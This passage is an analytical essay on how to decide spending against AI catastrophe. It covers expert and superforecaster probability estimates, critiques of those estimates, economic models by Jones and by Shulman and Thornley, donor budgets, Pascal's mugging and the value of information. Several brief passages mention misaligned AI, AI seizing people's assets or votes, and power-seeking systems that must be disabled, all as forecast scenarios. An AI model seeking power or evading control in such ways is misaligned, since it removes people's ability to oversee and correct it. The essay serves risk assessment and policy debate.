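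The accord does not require companies to give the public the warning that investors get. Companies that sell shares in the United States have to disclose the main risks to their business, and Basu notes that Anthropic said in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lawyers include remote dangers in such documents to prevent lawsuits, so the sentence is poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely. But a company that has told its investors this can hardly tell a legislator that warnings about AI don't deserve an answer.

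## How much to spend when the probability is uncertain

A funder who wants to know whether a program is worth its price needs four numbers: the probability p of the harm without the program, the share r of that probability that the program would remove, the loss L if the harm happens, and the cost c. The program prevents an expected loss of p × r × L, so it is worth funding if

p × r × L > c

The money usually has other good uses. If the best of them would return k dollars of benefit per dollar spent, the program has to return more than that, so the test becomes p × r × L > k × c.

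Suppose a research program costs $1 billion and would remove 1% of the danger (r), and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion (L), a little less than the world economy produces in a year. Then r × L is $1 trillion, and the program breaks even if the probability of catastrophe (p) is 0.1%. If the same money could buy vaccines worth $5 for every dollar, p would have to be 0.5% for the program to do as well. If the program would remove only 0.01% of the danger, p would have to be 10% just to break even, ignoring the vaccines. So r matters as much as p, though people argue about p far more often.

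*The Terminator* supplies none of the four numbers. The war happens because the screenwriters wanted one, so the film gives no p. It shows enormous numbers of deaths, but not how much to pay to avoid each one. It doesn't give the cost of preventing the war, and its main remedy is time travel, so it can't show how much real spending would reduce the risk.

A funder could assign zombies a tiny probability p and a huge loss L, but nobody can estimate r, the share of the danger that a fence or a vaccine would remove. That would require knowing how a corpse could get up and walk, and there is no known way. With AI, researchers can measure how often a monitoring tool catches today's models breaking rules. They can only guess how well it would work on a far more capable system, but people can debate their estimates.

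### Where the probabilities for AI come from

People in the field call their estimate of p "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes it as a best guess and points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. People also disagree about what counts as doom, and some include outcomes short of extinction.

The best-known survey, from 2023, reached 2,778 AI researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered a question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures. Attendees at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% before it began, which mostly shows how much the estimates depend on who is asked.

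Forecasting tournaments require people to explain their forecasts and read one another's explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in late 2022 in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds. The institute now also surveys a standing panel. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025.

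| Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2026 panel, if progress to 2030 is slow | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026 panel, if progress to 2030 is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
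| AI experts, late 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause a "catastrophic" harm by 2030 | 21.5% |

The last figure is a mean and the others are medians. Well-known individuals tend to give higher numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic".

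The 21.5% from Saeri and colleagues, which looks the most alarming, covers any harm they counted as catastrophic, meaning more than $100 billion in financial loss, more than a million deaths or comparable damage to society. A loss of just over $100 billion would be about a thousandth of the loss in the earlier example. Even with such a high p, a $1 billion program against it would have to remove almost 5% of the danger to break even.

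Saeri and colleagues also come close to asking about r. When the experts assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by governments and companies, their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and their estimate for misalignment fell from about 17% to 9%. That suggests an r of roughly one half. However, nobody told the experts what the efforts would be or what they would cost, so each may have imagined a different package, and an estimate of r can't justify a budget without an estimate of c.

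### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, who called such estimates "not meaningful", make their full argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic with past cases, a theory or a good track record, and that none of these is available for extinction caused by AI.

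An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past cases because thousands of similar drivers have had accidents. Forecasters have tried comparing AI with the industrial revolution and with the extinction of animals, but neither comparison helps much in judging whether people will lose control of a superintelligence. Astronomers can use theory to work out how often a large asteroid should hit Earth, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough. Nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of an exact probability about human behavior comes from a Sherlock Holmes story, in which Holmes gives himself a two-thirds chance of catching a thief. He can be that exact because he can predict the thief's behavior and is uncertain only about which plaster bust hides the jewel.

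A forecaster's good record doesn't help either, because it shows almost nothing about how well he estimates the probability of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still say 1% when the true probability is one in a million. Some scoring methods also give him a reason to round up, because they impose an infinite penalty for calling an event impossible if it then happens.

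Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the surveys are biased toward high estimates, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to work on it. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read off a graph. Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a government can't fairly restrict people's freedom based on such numbers, and should choose policies that are useful even if the risk is negligible.

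#### The replies

One reader answered that uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, since that claim is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. The reader also thought that a good policy should be useful if the risk turns out to be high, not only if it is negligible. Both points seem right.

In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus defended the use of probabilities, arguing that they let people track who predicts AI progress well and can be used alongside scenarios. Tracking accuracy is a good reason to publish forecasts about the next few years, but it doesn't solve the problem of checking a forecast of extinction.

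A researcher whom Marcus had quoted on his blog made a more useful point in the comments. People need p(doom) only for a particular decision, he or she argued, so they should work out the threshold for that decision first. The $1 billion program breaks even at 0.1%. The experts' median of 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are both above that, so a funder who accepts the other three numbers doesn't have to decide which group is right. The disagreement would matter for a measure with a threshold of 1%, which is between the two estimates. This approach doesn't help against a skeptic who puts the risk near zero or doubts that the program would remove 1% of it.

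Another reader raised a difficulty for both sides. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such clear starting point, because companies try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. Anyone who estimates p has to guess how much of this work will happen anyway, and the program's r includes only what the program would add to that work.

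### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies the standard tools of his field. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of people. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 per person that the American economy produces in a year.

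In the model, people spend part of their income each year on reducing a single risk of extinction that comes due at the end of the period. The main version assumes that:

- the risk is 1% over ten years;
- no amount of spending could remove more than half of it;
- spending one whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part;
- the welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

The optimal spending in the model is then 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

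| Assumption | Recommended share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main version | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A future generation as large as the present population also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The recommended share averaged 8.1%. The share was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In about 33%, the best choice was to spend nothing, generally because the risk was low and the spending ineffective.

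These percentages are hard to reconcile with their inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to count ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year when calculating what people give up.

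The budget test gives a different answer from the same assumptions. In the model, the first dollars do the most good, reducing the risk at a rate of about 0.35 percentage points for each year's GDP. This reduction is worth about $35,000 per person for every $85,000 spent, or about 40 cents on the dollar. Spending would be worth the cost only if the risk were above about 2.4%. The researchers' median estimate of 5% would pass the test if they meant the next decade or so, but the superforecasters' 0.38% would not.

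The result depends heavily on the assumed effect of spending a year's GDP, which nobody has measured. With Jones's figures, the first $1 billion of American spending would remove only about 0.001% of the risk, compared with 1% in the earlier example. A small program aimed at an obvious gap could do far better than that, so a poor result in the model is a reason to estimate r separately for each program rather than reject them all.

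### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, look at a specific package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and argue as follows:

1. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together that makes about 17%, or 1.85% per decade.
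2. An American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
3. The package would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
4. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value that the Department of Transportation uses, they are worth $1.27 trillion.
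5. Discounting that sum by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, which is more than the package costs.

Most of these choices are cautious. The benefits are more than 20 times the cost with the department's main value of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3% and a reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. To defend it, they ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know, and to consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They judge this plausible but have not measured it. If the reduction were only 0.05 percentage points, the package would fail on the cautious values.

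AI also accounts for very little of the money. Of the roughly $320 billion in the breakdown, up to $10 billion goes to AI safety and governance, and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics. The package could pass even if the AI part achieved nothing.

On the cautious values, spending $10 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate of 10% per century is about 1% per decade, so the spending would have to remove about 0.15% of the risk. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100, spread evenly, is about 0.05% per decade, so it would have to remove about 3%. Someone who accepts the lower estimate can still support the spending, but needs a much better account of what it would achieve.

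### What donors spend now

*ai safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists the main charitable donors to AI safety. The largest, Coefficient Giving, is the new name of Open Philanthropy.

| Donor | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |

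With the smaller donors included, the list adds up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of the figures are guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because donors fund one another. The list leaves out governments' and AI companies' own spending, so it is a minimum for the field.

Jones thought most scenarios would justify spending one percent of American GDP, which is about $290 billion a year, or 160 times as much as these donors expect to give. The AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package would cost at most $1 billion a year, which the donors have already exceeded. The two papers therefore give very different impressions of how neglected the subject is. But Shulman and Thornley were estimating what a list of projects might cost, and did not claim that further projects would be a waste.

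Others have proposed a fixed share. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their budgets on assessing and reducing AI's risks, according to SciTechDaily's *When Science Fiction Becomes Science Fact* (2024). A fixed share is easy to check, but it doesn't depend on whether the last million dollars would reduce any danger. Funders have to apply the budget test to the next program, not to the field as a whole. If donors have already paid for the most promising work, the next billion dollars will have a lower r than the last.

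### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying a probability by a loss can lead to very bad decisions when the loss has no limit. In a thought experiment that Yudkowsky called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. Suppose he threatens 10^30 people and you give him a 1 in 10^20 chance of telling the truth. The expected loss is 10^10 lives, more than the population of the Earth, so by this calculation you should pay. If you lower the probability, he can threaten more people.

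The name refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. Philosophers and others have proposed several ways to avoid paying the mugger, and each has a cost:

- **Ignore tiny probabilities.** The 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested treating anything below 1 in 10,000 as zero, since a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying in the next day. But an airline could then skip the safety checks on every flight, because the risk on each one is smaller than that.
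- **Put a ceiling on the loss.** Extra zeros then make no difference, but neither does any real increase in harm above the ceiling.
- **Lower the probability as the claim grows.** Robin Hanson reasoned that very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of so many others, so it is very unlikely that you are one of them. Some people are, however, such as a president with nuclear weapons, and the rule must leave room for evidence of that.

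Shulman and Thornley propose that governments spend no more than people alive today would pay to reduce their own risk of death. Some supporters of spending argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent the lives of countless future people. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument "overshoots". It would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. One example is building underground colonies whose residents could never leave.

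Whether AI risk is a case of Pascal's mugging depends on how likely a catastrophe is. At 5% or 10% it clearly isn't, because people buy insurance against much less likely events. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 works out at about 1 in 20,000 per year. An American's chance of dying on the road is about 1 in 8,000 per year, and people don't consider spending on road safety a case of Pascal's mugging.

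The chance that a particular program prevents the catastrophe is much smaller. For the $1 billion program at its break-even point, it is 0.1% × 1%, or 1 in 100,000. Buffon's rule would forbid the program, but it would also forbid many ordinary safety measures that are unlikely to save any given person.

Some skeptics would use far lower probabilities. AI as Normal Technology mentions that Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than they would accept for an optimist, which implies something like 0.015%. At that probability, the $1 billion program would fail the test because it costs more than the expected loss it would prevent, which is only $150 million. A supporter would be arguing like the mugger if they responded by adding trillions of future people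 to L without new evidence about p or r.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about probabilities that aren't tiny. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk could seem to justify stopping AI development, and they think the 1% has no sound basis. A ceiling on L doesn't answer this objection. The only remedies are better evidence and measures that depend less on the estimate.

### Paying to find out

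Research and monitoring can be worth paying for even when a costly restriction is not, because what people learn may improve their later decisions. Economists call this benefit the value of information.

Suppose that an AI catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and that a long pause in AI development would prevent it at a cost of 50. Research costs 1 unit. If the danger is real, the research has a 50% chance of revealing it, and if not, a 10% chance of raising a false alarm. The table shows the average cost of three policies for people who start with different estimates of the danger.

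| Policy | Danger 0.5% likely | Danger 2% likely | Danger 25% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 20 | 250 |
| Pause now | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Do research, and pause only if it finds danger | 8.6 | 16.4 | 136 |

Without research, a pause is worth its cost only if the danger is at least 5% likely. The research is worth its cost if the danger is at least about 1.25% likely, even though it misses half of the real dangers. For someone who puts the probability of danger at 2%, research is the best of the three policies and pausing now is the worst.

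The advantage disappears if no possible finding would change the decision, or if the answer would come too late. It also disappears for anyone who puts the risk above about 8.5% in this example, because it is then better to pause at once and do the research during the pause. People who put the risk at 25% are therefore consistent in saying that more research is not enough.

The downsides of a pause include the benefits it would delay, which may be large. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts of a ten-year increase in life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from certain diseases if progress is rapid. These forecasts are as hard to check as forecasts of catastrophe.

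#### Which findings would change people's minds

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried to measure how much people would learn from different events. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their estimates of extinction by AI before 2100, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how likely each event was and how far it would move their own estimates, so an event scored well only if it could plausibly happen and would change those estimates.

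The scores below are percentages of the highest possible value, which a question would reach if its answer removed all doubt.

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffective response? | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems take away many people's assets, votes or freedom of movement? | 3.55% |
| Do developers have to disable or destroy an AI that seeks power? | 1.59% |
| Does a machine match human intelligence on a set of tests? | 0.14% |

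The last question was one of the most popular on existing forecasting sites, and among the least informative. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. A funder who wants to learn about the danger should therefore pay people to watch for specific kinds of harm and misbehavior as well as higher test scores.

The best question scored only about 6%, so no single discovery is likely to end the argument, and the highest-scoring event is one that nobody wants to wait for. Only eight people gave scores, so the exact figures are unreliable. The experts cared more than the superforecasters about whether researchers had managed to align advanced systems. But McCaslin and colleagues got people who disagree about p to name in advance what would change their estimates. Legislators could use such events in the kind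 of blueprint that Bommasani and colleagues proposed.
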